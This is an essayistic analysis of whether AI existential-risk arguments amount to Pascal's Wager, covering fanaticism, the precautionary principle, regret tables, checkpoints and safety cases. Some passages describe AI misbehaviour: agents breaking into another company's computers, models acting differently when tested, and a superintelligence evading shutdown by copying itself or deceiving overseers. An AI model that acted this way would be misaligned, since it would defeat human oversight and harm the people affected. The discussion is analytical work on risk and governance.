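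| Trades | Years of happy life | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 10^1,000 | 37% |
| 10,000 | 10^10,000 | 0.0045% |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | less than 1 in 10²¹ |

After 50,000 trades you will almost certainly die that night. If you think this is worse than a guaranteed year, you must either refuse one of the trades, even though every trade has the same terms, or deny that a series of improvements always leaves you better off.

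In *In defense of fanaticism*, Wilkinson (2020) accepts fanaticism because he thinks the alternatives are worse. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* explains that doubling every good and bad effect of a choice seemingly shouldn't change what you ought to choose. Wilkinson argues that people who reject fanaticism must either give up this kind of consistency or let absurdly small differences in probability decide what they do.

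Refusing the mugger because you think value has a ceiling raises another difficulty. If each extra happy life adds less than the one before, the value a new life adds depends on how many happy lives there have already been. To decide whether to take a gamble today, you might then need to know how well the ancient Egyptians lived, though nothing you do can affect them. In *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, Wilkinson defends this argument against recent objections.

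Every known way to avoid fanaticism has drawbacks, so calling an argument Pascalian is not enough to refute it. But critics can fairly ask whether an argument about AI works only if fanaticism is true.

### Tiny probabilities and vast futures

Some arguments for reducing existential risk come close to needing the reasoning of Pascal's Wager. In 2013 Bostrom calculated what humanity could lose if it went extinct. If a billion people at a time can live on Earth for another billion years, and each lives for a century, there will be 10¹⁶ future lives. Reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point would then save 100 million lives in expectation. When he also counted computer-based minds spread across space, he found that reducing the risk by "one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point" is worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives.

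Bostrom's tiny number is the change that somebody might make to the risk of extinction, not the risk itself. But almost any action could plausibly raise or lower that risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a dialogue by Dylan Balfour, a new mugger uses this to get a free drink from Pascal's descendant in a pub. He relies on plausible facts about the long-term future and a realistic, minute chance that buying a stranger a pint will affect it, rather than on magic.

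The blogger Ozy Brennan, who thinks AI risk deserves attention, rejects this kind of reasoning in *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*. People can't judge a one in a sextillion chance, and once they try, they have to consider every other equally unlikely possibility. Delaying a stranger on his way home might lead him and his wife to conceive the wisest person who ever lived, and humanity's extinction might make room for a species of happy and virtuous crabs. Nobody knows whether these are more or less likely than one in a sextillion, so the calculation gives no guidance.

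A high risk of extinction also makes a vast future less likely, as Thorstad has pointed out in other work. If the risk were 10% in every century, humanity could expect to survive about nine more centuries, not ten million. Eliminating this century's risk would add only one century to that. The astronomical figures depend on the risk being high now and later falling almost to zero, which needs a separate argument.

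### Ordinary probabilities and people alive today

Other arguments about AI don't depend on a vast future population. If AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone, and about 8 billion people are alive, the expected loss is 800 million lives. Brennan asked people who work in AI safety how likely humanity is to go extinct in the next decade, and they gave figures such as 10%, 20% and 50%. None of them gave a tiny probability and then appealed to septillions of future people. Brennan would say about 1% if forced to pick a number, which still means an expected loss of 80 million lives.

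The psychologist and entrepreneur Dylan Evans made a well-known version of the accusation in *The Great AI Swindle* (2015), before such figures became common. He accepted that superintelligent machines might be dangerous but thought other risks were more pressing and more probable. He compared the case for spending money on the danger to Pascal's mugging, and said it is "easy to make the sums come out right" by inventing billions of imaginary future people. He suggested that clever people accept the argument because they like to see themselves as saviours of mankind, and that some also make money from it.

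Evans didn't say how low he thought the probability was. LessWrong commenters accused him of treating an improbable risk as if it were as absurdly improbable as a mugger having magic powers. One thought insurance was a better comparison, since people pay a modest amount for protection against an unlikely disaster. Another said that AI would be a serious problem even if it made up only 5 or 10% of the total existential risk in the next century. *Pascal's mugging*, an entry in an encyclopaedia for effective altruists, also says that people misapply the term to any case with high stakes, whatever the probability.

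Yudkowsky also rejects the accusation. He says he invented the term to illustrate a fallacy, and that people who worry about existential risk shouldn't argue from small probabilities of huge effects. He objects to Pascal's Wager because people use it to shut down discussion of whether something is plausible, by claiming that the probability doesn't matter, however small.

This suggests a simple way to tell the arguments apart, which is to make the probability a million times smaller and see what remains.

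| Argument | Expected value | With the probability a million times smaller |
|---|---|---|
| Pascal's Wager | infinite | infinite |
| Bostrom's calculation with computer-based minds | 10²⁰ lives | 10¹⁴ lives |
| A 10% chance that 8 billion people die | 800 million lives | 800 lives |

The change makes no difference to the Wager. Bostrom's figure falls, but it is still more than ten thousand times the number of people alive today. The argument from present lives loses nearly all its force, because many ordinary dangers threaten more than 800 people, and anyone who uses that argument therefore has to defend the 10%.

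### A 10% without a record

A more careful critic may accept all this and ask where the 10% comes from. Pascal's probability of one half wasn't small either. He chose it because he thought reason could not settle whether God exists, and some philosophers reply that if we know nothing about a question, we claim evidence we don't have by giving it any probability. The same problem arises with a mugger who says he is 90% sure that his magic will work. His 90% matters little compared with the probability a sensible person would give his story.

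On this view, the probabilities in arguments for AI risk have too little support. Somebody describes a catastrophe, nobody can refute the description, and listeners feel it would be arrogant to give it less than a few per cent. But a good storyteller could persuade them to give the same few per cent to many other catastrophes. Someone who gave 10% to each of ten incompatible ways for the world to end would be certain of doom. High stakes also discourage people from asking how little support the number has. Nobody would spend much to avoid a 10% chance of losing a bicycle if that figure had come from a chain of reasoning about bicycles that did not yet exist.

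This objection exposes a weakness in Brennan's comparisons. Brennan says that 10% is an ordinary probability, like the chance of finding free ice cream at a library that offers it on one unknown day of the week, and notes that about 1% of people have red hair. But the ice cream probability follows from the number of days in a week, and anyone can check the red hair figure by counting people. A probability for AI extinction may be just as large but less well founded.

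However, the critic also has to estimate the probability. The expected loss is below 8,000 lives only if the probability is less than one in a million. No record supports a figure that low, so the critic would also be relying on argument alone. Refusing to give an estimate doesn't avoid the decision, just as NASA would still have had to decide whether to launch *Challenger* if it had refused to estimate the risk.

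There is more evidence for AI risk than for the mugger's threat. People have seen AI systems become far more capable and agents break into another company's computers, while nobody has seen magic from outside the Matrix. Brennan adds that people who develop batteries or malaria vaccines would laugh if someone asked whether their work might kill everyone, while many AI developers say that theirs might. Developers can be wrong about a machine that nobody has built, and some may benefit from making it sound powerful. Still, the mugger's story has no comparable evidence, and the evidence about AI can change. The 10% ought to fall if AI progress stalled or if researchers learned to check a system's goals reliably.

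The careful critic therefore objects that the probabilities have no firm basis, which is different from calling the worry a Pascal's Wager. This objection is a good reason to trust an estimate of 10% much less than an insurer's 10%, but it doesn't show that the true risk is tiny.

### One person's share

A commenter on Brennan's essay who works in AI safety applied the accusation to careers in the field. Even if the risk of extinction is large, the commenter suggested, the chance that one person's work will prevent it is tiny, so choosing such a career might still be like paying Pascal's mugger.

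Voting raises the same question. Suppose your vote has a one in 10 million chance of deciding an election, and the better government would be worth $100 to each of 300 million people. The total benefit is $30 billion, so your vote has an expected value of $3,000. Most people don't think it is fanatical to vote for this reason. Now suppose that 100,000 people working on AI safety could together reduce the risk of extinction from 10% to 9%. That would save 80 million lives in expectation, or 800 for each worker. On average, each worker would reduce the risk by one in 10 million, the same as your chance of deciding the election.

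In both cases, each person's chance is small because many people share in a substantial effect. But the mugger's victims can't add their small chances together to make a large one, because he is no more likely to have magic powers if a million people each give him five dollars than if one person does.

But the comparison with voting assumes that we know what the group can achieve. Election officials count the votes, and a vote for a candidate never counts against her. Nobody has a similar count for AI safety, and some of the work might increase the danger. For example, safety researchers helped develop methods for making language models follow human preferences, and these methods also helped companies turn the models into popular products. If 100,000 people would do as much harm as good, their average contribution is zero, however many lives are at stake.

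### Karnofsky's correction

In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained why people should distrust very high estimates of how much good something will do. Evaluators make mistakes, and a project that seems a thousand times better than the rest is more likely than an ordinary one to owe its estimate to a mistake. Brennan makes a similar point using the term *optimizer's curse*. If you always choose the option with the highest estimate, you will tend to choose options you have overestimated.

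Karnofsky's method starts with a *prior*, a view of how good projects usually are before you look at a particular one. Suppose their values follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a spread (standard deviation) of 1. You then estimate that a project is worth X, and errors in such estimates have a spread of s. If these errors also follow a bell curve, the best guess at the project's real value is:

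corrected value = X / (1 + s²)

| Estimate (X) | Spread of errors (s) | Corrected value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 9.9 |

In the first three rows, the error is as large as the estimate, and the corrected value falls as the estimate grows. The estimate of 1,000 has a corrected value of only 0.001, lower than that of the estimate of 1. This answers the mugger well, because he can always raise his offer but can't make it more reliable. The last row shows that a large estimate can still have a high corrected value if the evidence for it is precise.

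The result depends heavily on the prior being a bell curve. With a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the chance that a project is worth more than 10 is less than one in 10²³, so the prior practically rules out a value of 1,000. Yet a few projects, such as the campaign that eradicated smallpox, have done vastly more good than most.

Suppose instead that one project in 10,000 is worth 1,000 and the others are worth nothing, and that an evaluator always recognises the excellent project but mistakes 1% of the others for excellent ones. Out of 10,000 projects, she will pick about 101, only one of which is excellent. Each pick has an expected value of about 10, almost ten thousand times as much as in Karnofsky's example. Both priors are guesses, and without a record of similar projects we have little basis for choosing between them.

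Karnofsky applied the correction to actions, not to the probability of extinction. In a later exchange on LessWrong, he agreed that it doesn't undermine the case for every charity that works on existential risk. He thought it does undermine the case for those that rely on the size of the stakes and offer no strong evidence that they can help. An estimate that donations to AI safety save a million future lives per dollar therefore needs a large correction, but the 10% risk of extinction may be unaffected.

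### Wagers in favour of building AI

The same reasoning can support building AI. Leben's *Pascal's Artificial Intelligence Wager* (2020) starts with the case against it. If AI might plausibly destroy humanity, and that would be an infinite loss, no finite benefit could justify the risk. He requires the danger to be plausible so that the argument doesn't also forbid things like the Large Hadron Collider. He finds the argument extremely credible as far as it goes, but thinks it overlooks the possibility that humanity goes extinct because it has no superintelligent AI to protect it from some other threat. Leben concludes that the two infinite losses cancel out, so only the finite benefits matter, such as an end to poverty and disease, which favour building AI.

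Leben applies the many gods objection to AI, with one catastrophe for people who build it and another for people who don't. But infinite losses don't cancel in the way Leben's argument requires, because adding a finite benefit to an infinite loss still leaves an infinite loss. The end of poverty therefore can't break the tie. If the losses are finite, they cancel only when the two catastrophes are equally likely and equally bad. To find out whether they are, people would have to compare the risk of building AI with the risk of going without it, which the Wager seemed to make unnecessary.

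Supporters of fast development can also appeal to the interests of people alive today. About 60 million people die each year, so if AI would end all death as soon as it arrived, each year of delay would lead to 60 million avoidable deaths. Avoiding a 10% risk of extinction, with its expected loss of 800 million lives, would then justify a delay of about 13 years, while avoiding a 1% risk would justify only about 16 months. This calculation favors speed by assuming that AI would abolish death at once, and favors caution by assuming that the delay would remove the whole risk. It also leaves out future generations, whom extinction would prevent from existing. Still, the arguments for speed and caution have the same form, so their form gives no reason to prefer either.

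Roko's basilisk is a stranger wager, in favor of building AI. According to The New Republic, a LessWrong user called Roko imagined a future AI that is generally benevolent but tortures for eternity anyone who failed to help create it. On this reasoning, people should start building it now to be safe. However, a different AI might torture everyone who did help, and nothing makes Roko's more likely. Once the AI existed, it would also gain little from carrying out the threat, since torturing people couldn't change what they had already done.

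Cory Doctorow's *A Pascal's Wager for AI Doomers*, published on Pluralistic in April 2026, applies the wager both to people who fear superhuman AI and to people trying to build it. On stage with Doctorow in Montreal, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio had argued that the mere possibility of superhuman AI doing terrible things made it irresponsible not to take precautions. Doctorow, who doesn't think today's methods will lead to intelligence, thought this sounded like Pascal's Wager. He asked, "how do you know when you've lost?" By his count, people had already spent more than $1.4 trillion trying to create a godlike machine, and Sam Altman wanted another $2 to 3 trillion. If that failed, he argued, believers could always say the machine needed more computing power, even after they had surrounded the sun with solar panels.

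His question is a better objection to the companies' spending than to Bengio's precautions, since Bengio wasn't asking anyone to keep spending until a godlike AI appeared.

Doctorow then offered Bengio a "side-bet". Bengio wants an international effort to produce safe, open AI as a public good. Doctorow proposed that they first build open alternatives to the technology that large corporations control, because he regards those corporations as artificial life forms that have already escaped human control. If a dangerous AI still threatened humanity afterwards, he would help Bengio mobilise the same engineers against it. This proposal is attractive because the first project could be worthwhile whether or not superintelligence ever arrives, so nobody has to agree on a probability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the first version of Pascal's argument had the same attraction,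 because Pascal claimed that people who bet on God lose nothing if they are wrong. He imagined an opponent replying, "I may perhaps wager too much." Bengio could raise the same objection, because if dangerous AI arrives soon, the engineers may still be busy with the first project.

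## What should follow from not knowing?

Two people can agree that nobody has a theory of general intelligence and still draw opposite conclusions. One thinks that without a theory nobody has shown that advanced AI is dangerous, so there is no case for holding it back, while the other thinks nobody can show that it is safe, so companies should not build it. They disagree about who has the burden of proof and what people should do while nobody can meet it.

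### Cowen's demand for a model

The economist Tyler Cowen made a well-known version of the first argument in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (Marginal Revolution, March 2023). Nobody foresaw what the printing press would lead to, and Cowen thinks nobody can foresee the long-run effects of AI either. He recommends "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario, including extinction, as unlikely. He also warns that people who argue at length about an unknown future tend to become gloomier, because destruction is easier to describe than the ways a society holds together.

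In April 2023, Tyler Cowen asked on Marginal Revolution for a refereed paper in a leading science journal with a formal model showing that the risk from AGI is fairly high. He had looked at Carlsmith's report and thought it did not come close. In a podcast interview quoted in *Tyler Cowen's challenge to develop an 'actual mathematical model' for AI X-Risk*, he pointed out that people worried about COVID or climate change have models that others can inspect and test against data. He thought that if the risk from AGI were even 30%, somebody should be able to model how the disaster would happen. He granted that the lack of such a paper doesn't make the claims wrong.

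A missing paper is evidence against the risk only if someone would probably have written it had the risk been real. Kovarik and colleagues gave a reason to doubt that someone would have, since any model detailed enough to be informative about extinction may be too complex to solve, whether or not the danger exists. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the challenge did build a simple model, in which alignment improves at first and then collapses once AI systems become better at deceiving people than people are at overseeing them. By the commenter's account, Cowen agreed that the model was cool but not actual evidence. That is fair, since the model had no data. But nobody can collect data on human extinction, so it is hard to see what would satisfy him.

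Richard Ngo, who then worked at OpenAI, agreed that researchers had been remiss about writing formal papers but doubted that a formal model would help much. He wanted to establish misaligned, power-seeking AGI as a credible hypothesis. He thought most people who found it credible would want to investigate it, whether they put the chance at 10% or 90%. A research grant needs much less justification than a worldwide ban, and Cowen seems to accept something like this lower standard, since he has funded alignment research himself.

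Cowen's agnosticism is less convincing. He writes that no one can predict even the medium-term effects of such technologies, yet he expects AI's benefits to considerably outweigh its harms and thinks it could prolong American dominance. If he can make those forecasts, other people can forecast harm. Also, an outcome isn't necessarily unlikely just because each specific route to it is. In a marathon with 100 evenly matched runners, each has a 1% chance of winning, but if 30 of them are Kenyan, the chance of a Kenyan winner is 30%. Someone who is truly agnostic about AI doesn't know what share of the possible futures end in extinction, so they can't call extinction unlikely.

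Scott Alexander objected to this step from uncertainty to reassurance in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. Cowen called the reply a "gross misrepresentation" in Marginal Revolution's *Thursday assorted links*, because Alexander had ignored his point that AI development is happening anyway. Cowen had already considered whether you would board a plane with no idea whether it could land. He answered that staying on the ground isn't possible, since the stable period most Americans grew up in is ending whatever they do, and other countries, especially China, would carry on without them. This may be right, but it is a prediction about politics that doesn't follow from ignorance about AI, and it leaves open how fast to develop AI and with what safeguards. The forecaster Leopold Aschenbrenner argues in For Our Posterity's *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk* that people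 can accept that AI development will go ahead and still work on controlling the technology. He adds that Cowen had once called recent AI progress unpredictable too, and that the people who predicted it correctly are now worried about control.

### Yudkowsky's missing fire alarm

In 2017 many AI researchers thought AGI was too far away for anyone to do useful work on its safety. Yudkowsky answered them in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. He begins with a 1968 experiment in which students filled out a questionnaire while smoke poured into the room. Students reacted 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke. Yudkowsky thinks people hold back because they are afraid of looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, yet people leave when it rings because everyone knows that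 everyone else has heard it.

Yudkowsky predicts that no event will do the same for AGI. There may be many warning signs, but people will always be able to argue about them. Experts can't be relied on to give warning, because a breakthrough can feel distant even to the people about to make it. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he oversaw one. Yudkowsky once attended a panel of eminent AI researchers, most of whom agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident nobody could do within two years. After a silence, two gave tentative answers.

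The Wright and Fermi examples both involve inventions that came earlier than predicted. Someone could as easily list inventions that came late or never, starting with Good's ultraintelligent machine. Yudkowsky accepts that people who said "fifty years" were sometimes right. But he claims that experts felt equally sure whether they were right or wrong, so their confidence is weak evidence about the date.

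The reaction to the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 fits his prediction about smoke. Ajeya Cotra called the attack a major warning shot, while Jerry Kaplan blamed it on an incompetently run test, though they disagreed little about what the agents had done.

Yudkowsky's argument is a good reason to start safety research before anyone knows when AGI will arrive. It doesn't show that developers must prove their systems safe before building them, and he doesn't claim in the essay that it does. That conclusion also requires a rule about who bears the burden of proof when a mistake could be irreversible.

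### The precautionary principle

The best-known answer is the *precautionary principle*, roughly "better safe than sorry". Its supporters often cite asbestos. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, early warnings about such substances went unheeded for lack of scientific proof, and the proof often came too late to prevent severe harm.

The precautionary principle has many versions. Under the 1992 Rio Declaration, lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. The 1998 Wingspread statement is stronger because it calls for precautionary measures and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the risky activity. Applied to AI, the Rio version would mean that lacking a theory of general intelligence is no reason to put off all action. Only the Wingspread version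 would require a company to show that its system was safe.

The philosopher Neil Manson found three parts in every version of the precautionary principle: a kind of damage, a standard of evidence linking the activity to the damage, and a remedy (summarised in Turner and Hartzell, 2004, *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*). If the damage is a catastrophe and the standard is mere possibility, Manson calls the result the *catastrophe principle*, under which people should take precautions against any activity that might, for all anyone knows, lead to catastrophe. But for all anyone knows, the precautions might lead to catastrophe too. A ban on advanced AI, for example, could leave humanity without the means to stop a pandemic. The principle then forbids both building AI and banning it, much as the many gods objection turns Pascal's Wager against itself.

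The obvious fix is to require some evidence of danger first. Turner and Hartzell point out that this requirement can go too far, because a principle meant for scientific uncertainty is useless if people must settle the science before applying it.

### A regret table

Decision theorists have tried to turn precaution into an exact rule that doesn't use probabilities. One such rule is *minimax regret*. The regret of a choice is how much worse it turns out than the best choice available in the same circumstances, and the rule is to pick the option whose largest possible regret is smallest.

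Suppose that precautions against AI cost 10 whatever happens, and that going ahead costs nothing if AI is safe and 100 if it isn't.

| | AI is safe | AI is not safe | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take precautions | cost 10, regret 10 | cost 10, regret 0 | 10 |
| Go ahead | cost 0, regret 0 | cost 100, regret 90 | 90 |

Precaution is better by a wide margin. A further possible case is that AI is safe and would have prevented some other disaster, so delaying it loses 100 on top of the usual 10.

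| | AI is safe | AI is not safe | AI would have prevented a disaster | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take precautions | regret 10 | regret 0 | cost 110, regret 110 | 110 |
| Go ahead | regret 0 | regret 90 | cost 0, regret 0 | 90 |

Now going ahead wins, even though nobody has learned anything about AI. A critic of AI could add a fourth case, in which AI does 200 worth of damage. Going ahead would then have a regret of 190, and precaution would win again. When a rule ignores probabilities, its result depends on which cases people choose to include.

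The result also depends on which options are compared. Suppose there is a third option, a slow release with safeguards, with a loss of 5 if AI is safe, 40 if it isn't, and 5 if it would have prevented a disaster. Its largest regret is 30, which is lower than that of either other option. The Wingspread statement calls for examining the full range of alternatives, which is sensible when only two have been offered.

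The choice of rule can also change the answer. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson imagines a dying lake and a chemical that might save it, might be unnecessary, or might do nothing. The chemical would also harm the animals that drink the water. Under minimax regret, people should add the chemical, because they would regret having let a curable lake die. Under *maximin*, the rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst case, they should leave the lake alone, because the worst outcome of adding the chemical is a dead lake and harmed animals. Each rule has supporters who consider it the precautionary one.

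Stephen Gardiner, another philosopher, limits the use of maximin to cases that meet four conditions:

- People cannot reliably estimate the probabilities.
- They care relatively little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees.
- The options they reject could have unacceptable outcomes.
- The outcomes they consider are realistic.

Cowen's radical uncertainty would satisfy the first condition, so on Gardiner's view it helps the case for precaution. Extinction satisfies the third. The second is doubtful, because many people care a great deal about the cures and wealth that AI might bring. The two sides disagree about the fourth, which requires the threats to be realistic. Someone has to judge which threats are realistic enough to consider, and should apply the same standard to disasters from AI and disasters from going without it.

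Assigning even rough probabilities makes the result depend less on which cases are listed. In the second table, precaution has the lower expected loss if the chance that AI is unsafe is more than 10 percentage points higher than the chance that it would have prevented a disaster. Forecasters disagree far too much for this to settle the matter, but adding a column for a far-fetched case with a tiny probability would hardly change the result.

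### Waiting for a checkpoint

A more relaxed response to ignorance is to carry on developing AI and stop if it starts to look dangerous. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs this as the *checkpoints argument*. Before a superintelligence could destroy humanity, people would have to build it, give up control of the resources it needs, automate the whole economy, let it have weapons of mass destruction, and fail to switch it off. The argument is that people can prevent the catastrophe because they could intervene at any of these checkpoints. Pinker's shorter answer to the danger of a doomsday computer is "don't build one." Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice and turn the computers off, though he has since become more worried.

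Swoboda and colleagues think that the later checkpoints offer little protection, because a superintelligence would be better than people at persuasion, hacking and planning, so it could take resources that nobody gave it and copy itself before anyone tried to switch it off. This reply depends heavily on the definition of superintelligence. Being better at an activity doesn't always bring much advantage, as with noughts and crosses, and it doesn't follow from the definition alone that a machine could steal enough electricity and computer chips to do without people. But the checkpoints argument depends just as heavily on the assumption that it couldn't.

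They find the first checkpoint more promising, but it works only if people can recognise a dangerous system before they finish building it and then agree to stop. New abilities have often surprised developers, and competition gives companies a reason to play down the risks. When the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, called for a six-month pause in March 2023, no leading AI company joined. That is only weak evidence about what companies would do after a frightening incident, since nothing like the attack on Hugging Face had happened by then.

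The attack is relevant to Schmidt's question. People noticed what the agents were doing and investigated, as he would expect, but only after the agents had broken into another company.

Having several checkpoints helps less than it seems, because they are not independent. If people missed the danger at the first checkpoint because the system looked harmless, they would probably miss it at the second for the same reason. Some checkpoints may also never come up as decisions. For example, nobody will ever be asked whether to automate the economy, because companies automate one job at a time.

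A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay suggested a partial remedy. People respond to fire alarms because they have practised since childhood, so perhaps they could also train themselves to respond to some chosen advance in AI, even a fairly arbitrary one. For example, a government could announce that if an agent copies itself to an outside computer without permission, its developer must stop using that model until independent investigators have reported. Without a theory, nobody could show that this was the right trigger, but people would debate whether such an event was serious before it happened, when nobody yet had a product to defend.

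### Resilience and attention to society

Some policies seem to avoid the dispute because they would be useful whichever side is right. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend *resilience*, which means preparing society now to limit the damage from whatever goes wrong. A hospital that can keep working when its network fails is better prepared for criminals, storms and rogue AI agents. Economists have defended similar "dual purpose" measures against environmental threats because they bring benefits even if the threat proves imaginary. Such measures do reasonably well in every column of a regret table.

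Resilience can't help after extinction, since nobody would be left to recover, but it can make extinction less likely by stopping smaller disasters from growing. Choosing between resilience and restricting access to powerful AI still requires a view on how powerful AI can become. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose policies that keep powerful AI in a few hands, partly because relying on a few companies makes society more fragile. Anyone who thinks that a single system could escape control and overpower everyone will want fewer people to have powerful AI.

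In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) review 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and propose a different change of focus. They find many bold claims with little support, and some papers that tie the danger to machines becoming conscious or aware of their own mortality. Few papers consider the infrastructure AI depends on, the power of large technology companies, or politics. Bareis and colleagues want researchers to pay less attention to the worst imaginable outcome and more to how AI is embedded in society, since any future AI would have to develop from those conditions.

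The review's sample limits what it can show about the risk argument. The reviewers left out blogs, books and commentaries, which they admit dominate the debate. Ngo said in 2023 that he knew of only one peer-reviewed paper that made the case for AI risk. Neither his argument nor Carlsmith's depends on machines being conscious, so finding that idea in weaker papers doesn't refute them.

The proposal is useful to both sides. Without a theory of intelligence, people can find out which computers an agent has access to, who can switch it off, and whether the company running it would lose money if it were switched off. It is harder to judge how much access is too much, because that depends on what the agent could do with it.

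### Safety cases

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a *safety case* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers of the most advanced AI systems should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy. OpenAI proposed in September 2026 that developers should have to make this kind of argument. This would put the burden of proof on developers, as the Wingspread statement would, but it requires an acceptable level of risk rather than certainty, and somebody still has to set that level.

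People can sometimes make a good case for safety without a theory. Doctors used general anaesthetics for more than a century without an agreed explanation of how they work, because experience showed which doses were safe. Testing can provide similar evidence about AI. If a system passes 3,000 independent tests without a failure, engineers can be 95% confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 such situations. To show that it fails less than once in a million, they would need about 3 million tests. But these figures hold only for situations like the tests, and some AI models, unlike patients under anaesthetic, behave differently when a situation looks like a test.

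How much theory a developer needs depends on what the safety case claims. The easiest claim is that the system can't do serious harm. Ordinary tests may be enough to show this for a weak system, but they may not be for a stronger one, because changing the software around a model can reveal abilities that earlier tests missed, as it did with the ARC-AGI-3 games.

A developer could instead claim that its safeguards would stop the system from doing harm even if it tried. Engineers can test this claim by attacking the safeguards, which requires knowledge of network and physical security more than of minds. The claim becomes weaker as the system becomes better than the engineers at finding ways past the safeguards.

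If a system is too capable for either argument to work, its developer would have to claim that it won't try to do harm. Supporting that claim requires knowing what goals training has produced and whether they will stay the same in untested situations, which is where a theory is most clearly missing. A developer who can't support the claim has to wait under a strict safety-case rule, but may go ahead if the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict AI, as Cowen's demand implies.
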